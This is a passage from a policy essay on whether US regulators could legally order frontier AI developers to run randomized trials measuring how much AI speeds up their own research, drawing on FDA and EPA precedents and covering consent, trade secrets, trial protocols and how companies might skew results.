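The SAFE AI Act would give a regulator the strongest basis for requiring trials. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on capabilities, though, CAISI would need benchmark scores more than a productivity trial. It might argue that it needed trials to decide how much oversight to require, but a company could challenge that in court. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

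The FRONTIER Act would be a weaker basis. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the July version gave the new regulator only "narrow" rulemaking authority.

Congress would therefore do better to write the power to order trials explicitly into a bill, and it still has time to do so. Rep. Don Beyer, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, invited further comments when they published an outline in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

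The White House has acted without a new statute, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps since April amount to a licensing system, even though its June executive order disclaimed any authority to create one. Such pressure might persuade a company to agree to a trial, but without a law the government would have trouble making the company follow the random assignment or hand over a result it disliked.

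### Drug trials after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to run a trial of a drug that is already on sale. Congress gave it this power in 2007. The FDA needs evidence of a serious risk, or data suggesting that there may be one. Before ordering a trial, it must also conclude that neither side-effect reports, nor its monitoring of health records, nor a simpler study would answer the question. The company pays for the trial. If it fails to comply, the law allows fines that start at $250,000 and can reach $10 million.

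A law on AI research could follow the same sequence, requiring company data first, then a review by outside assessors, and a trial only if the cause of an acceleration was still unclear.

Drug companies often finish required trials late. The FDA approves some drugs early, on limited evidence, on condition that a later trial confirms the benefit. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found 104 such approvals with unfinished trials. In 35 of these cases, at least one trial had passed its original completion date.

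It is hard to withhold something for a trial when people already use it. The FDA gave early approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. Many American doctors then prescribed it as standard care, so researchers struggled to find American women willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. They recruited most of the participants in Russia and Ukraine. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Researchers studying an AI developer's staff can't recruit in another country where nobody has the tool.

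In 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to start before the agency grants a drug accelerated approval. A licensing system like the MONITOR Act's could make a trial a condition of releasing a model. That would work less well for AI research, because a company can use a model to speed up its own work for months before asking to release it. The developer may also replace the model before the trial's results are in, whereas a drug stays the same for the years its trial takes.

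### Chemical test orders

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make manufacturers test a chemical that may pose an unreasonable risk, provided that existing information is insufficient and testing is necessary to fill the gap. It can also require testing if companies produce a lot of a chemical and many people come into contact with it. The manufacturers pay, and those that make the same chemical can share the cost of one set of tests.

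For decades the EPA rarely used this power. The original 1976 law required a formal regulation for each set of tests, which could take years. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews. In 2016 Congress let the agency order tests directly, but companies can still challenge the orders in court. In March 2022 the EPA ordered tests of how the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane affects bird reproduction. An industry group sued, and in July 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the order because the EPA had not adequately justified the need for the tests.

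A two-year court case would outlast several generations of AI models. To avoid one, the regulator would need to document why it could not answer its question with existing data. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a good example of such documentation, since METR had extensive access and still had to guess how much of the acceleration came from AI.

The comparison with chemicals fails mainly because an independent laboratory can test a sample by a standard method without the manufacturer's staff. A productivity trial needs the company's own researchers and code, and has no standard method yet. Its result may also depend on what those researchers hope it will find, unlike a chemical's toxicity.

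### Objections to compulsory trials

Companies would object that a trial exposes trade secrets, since descriptions of research tasks can reveal what they plan to build. This is a good reason to keep the tasks and code on the company's own computers. The regulator mainly needs to know how long each task took, what quality grade it received and which group it was randomly assigned to. Its staff can inspect a sample of the tasks on site.

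Someone also has to decide what the company may withhold from the public. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticizes an OpenAI proposal that would let developers make their own redactions, and recommends filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes. That would address the problem METR had with Anthropic's redactions. The regulator would have to take its promise of secrecy seriously, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the government may owe compensation to the owner of trade secrets it discloses after promising to keep them confidential.

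A regulator's order to a developer doesn't mean that the developer's employees agree to be studied. If a US federal agency ran or funded the trial, federal rules on human research would probably apply, and these normally require voluntary consent. But letting employees refuse would recreate the selection problem that damaged METR's second trial.

A company can limit the damage refusals do to a trial by choosing people at random, recording who refuses and reporting how much the refusals could change the result. Suppose 20% refuse, and AI makes the rest twice as fast. If AI wouldn't speed up those who refused, the average speedup across everyone is about 1.7x (using the same logarithmic average as METR's regression). If it would make them four times as fast, the average is about 2.3x. A regulator could work with that range, but if half the staff refused, the range would widen to 1.4x to 2.8x.

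Participants should not lose pay or promotions because they worked more slowly without AI. The operator should therefore withhold individual results from managers, and the company should leave the trial period out of performance reviews. A bonus for taking part would reduce refusals, as long as it did not depend on speed.

The disruption would be modest if the company spread the work over many people, as the earlier cost estimate assumed. Some work should be exempt. For example, an engineer responding to a cyberattack should not have to do without AI because of random assignment. The exemptions would have to be narrow, and the company should report how many hours they covered.

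Small developers have the best case against a mandate. With 50 eligible researchers doing five tasks each, a trial could reliably detect only speedups of about 1.25x or more, yet it would need nearly as many organizers as one at a large company. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Khan warns that even rules aimed only at the frontier can be a barrier to a startup that is about to reach it. The size of that barrier depends on where the threshold is and who pays. A regulator could charge all covered companies a fee based on revenue and use the money to run the trials.

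### How a company could influence the result

A company might want a low figure to avoid limits on its research, a high one to impress investors, or both.

A company could make the measured speedup smaller without falsifying any data. Suppose AI makes its researchers 2.1 times as fast, but for the trial the company picks tasks that suit AI slightly less than usual, chooses staff who are slightly worse at using it, and gives them a smaller budget for running agents. If each choice lowers the measured speedup by 10%, the result will be about 1.5x. The company could give a respectable reason for each choice.

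Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by installing software in its diesel cars that recognized the official test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. A regulator could similarly check whether a developer's researchers work differently during a trial by comparing the trial's computer logs with those from ordinary weeks. If they normally run six agents at once but run only two in the trial, the trial does not represent their usual work.

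The usual remedies each stop some kinds of manipulation.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the plan in advance | Changing the analysis after seeing the results | A plan that is biased from the start |
| Random assignment by an outsider | Moving convenient tasks or people into one arm | Choosing who and what enters the trial |
| Independent operator | Company control of tasks, time records and grading | Deliberately slow work, and pressure from whoever pays the operator |
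| Confidential reporting | Inflating the result for publicity | Understating it to avoid limits |

Registering a trial's plan only helps if someone checks the final report against it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this check for 67 clinical trials in leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly. For a required trial, the regulator should approve the plan before the company starts and compare the final report with it.

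An independent operator would make the most difference, because it could choose the tasks and staff. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private independent verification organizations, while the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. Hadfield, who helped develop the private model, argues that this model would attract investment and talent to a field where many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run service could be quicker to set up and more independent. Either model could work for productivity trials if the regulator, not the developer, chose and paid the operator.

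Confidential reporting could make it easier for a company to tell regulators one thing and investors another. Publishing the result would at least hold the company to the same number with both. If the full result must stay confidential, the regulator should require the company to explain any public productivity claim that differs from it. Securities law also penalizes companies that mislead investors, which gives a developer that is going public, such as Anthropic, another reason to be careful about its claims.

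### What the protocol would have to specify

A legal order would need a detailed protocol, because otherwise the company could settle open questions in its own favor. The most complete starting point for one is Kelly and colleagues' 33 guidelines for trials of AI, which are grouped under five principles. The table applies these principles to a trial of AI research.

| Principle | What a protocol for AI research should specify |
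|---|---|
| Construct validity (whether the trial measures the right thing) | What counts as finished research work, and how graders judge its quality |
| Internal validity (whether AI caused the difference) | What the draw assigns, the exact model version, and how the operator detects forbidden AI use |
| External validity (where else the result applies) | Which staff, tasks and working conditions the result should represent |
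| Statistical conclusion validity (whether the numbers support the claim) | The sample size, the main analysis and the smallest difference that would matter |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Who keeps the logs, data and code, and who checks them |

They recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about cause and effect, to reduce false alarms. With the same 80% power, a trial would need about 70% more tasks, so detecting a 1.1x speedup would take roughly 2,200 tasks instead of 1,300. The stricter threshold makes sense for a first claim that AI speeds up research at all. If the regulator wants to know by how much, its order should instead specify how narrow the confidence interval has to be.

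The guidelines also distinguish between disclosing what researchers did, sharing the materials, and having an independent party verify them. A developer will not publish its code and prompts, but a regulator could require verification in private. The verifier would check that the developer had registered its plan before collecting data, and would rerun the analysis to see whether it gave the reported result. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, even in fields that require researchers to share data and code.

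### What the result would trigger

There is no agreement on how much acceleration is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how far they have automated research without saying what level would trigger limits. It quotes an AI researcher from another study who doubts that a precise limit could capture the danger, because the more concrete a limit is, the less it has to do with the underlying risk. Khan similarly argues that a duty to monitor AI self-improvement can't bind anyone until people agree on how to measure it.

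Anthropic's twofold threshold applies to the company's overall pace, so a regulator using trials would need a separate limit for task speedup. It would also need to decide how to treat uncertainty.

Suppose the limit is 2x. A trial of 650 tasks gives an interval of about 10% on either side of the estimate, and one of 160 tasks gives about 20%. If the regulator acts only when the whole interval is above 2x, the estimate has to be at least 2.2x in the larger trial and 2.4x in the smaller one. A company that wants to avoid regulatory action would then benefit from a small, imprecise trial. The regulator could reverse this incentive by acting unless the whole interval is below 2x. The company would then need an estimate under about 1.8x in the larger trial, or under 1.65x in the smaller one.

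The law must also set a consequence for not finishing the trial. A $10 million fine like the FDA's would have little effect, since that is less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on staff in a quarter. A more effective rule would be to presume that the company is over the limit until it completes a valid trial. The regulator should waive this rule if a trial fails for reasons outside the company's control.

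Because a trial measures acceleration so indirectly, the regulator should first respond to a high result with closer scrutiny. It could require more frequent reporting, or send assessors to find out whether people still understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for this purpose. An auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company stops work that depends on it until they can. These audits test human oversight directly and need no comparison group, though they would not show how fast research is moving.

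### Narrower forms of a mandate

A universal mandate would require every frontier developer to run trials on a fixed schedule. This would treat competitors alike, but it would also commit the regulator to repeating a method that may stop working as fewer people are willing or able to work without AI.

Voluntary trials with public reporting would need no new law. But a company that ran four trials as imprecise as Google's and published only the highest result would overstate the speedup by about 15% on average. A public register would reveal the other three trials, provided the company had to enter each one before it began. The register would not help if a company ran no trials.

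Another option is a shared trial in which staff from several companies do the same prepared tasks. The companies could split the cost, as chemical manufacturers do, and none would have to reveal its own code. But the results for each company would be imprecise. If five companies each sent 50 engineers to do one task, and times varied as much as in Google's trial, the smallest average speedup that the combined trial could reliably detect would be about 1.3x. For a single company, it would be about 1.7x. A shared trial is therefore better for tracking the whole industry than for deciding whether to restrict one developer.

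A power held in reserve fits the legal precedents best. The regulator could order a trial if company data showed a sharp acceleration, assessors could not establish the cause, and knowing the cause would affect a decision. Most companies would therefore not face an order in a typical year.

A reserve power could easily be used too late. If the regulator ordered its first trial only after a sudden acceleration, it would have no earlier result to compare with and no team ready to run the trial. It should run one baseline trial at each large developer soon after the law takes effect, and keep a small team and an approved protocol ready afterward. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work, which would leave ample money for such a team.
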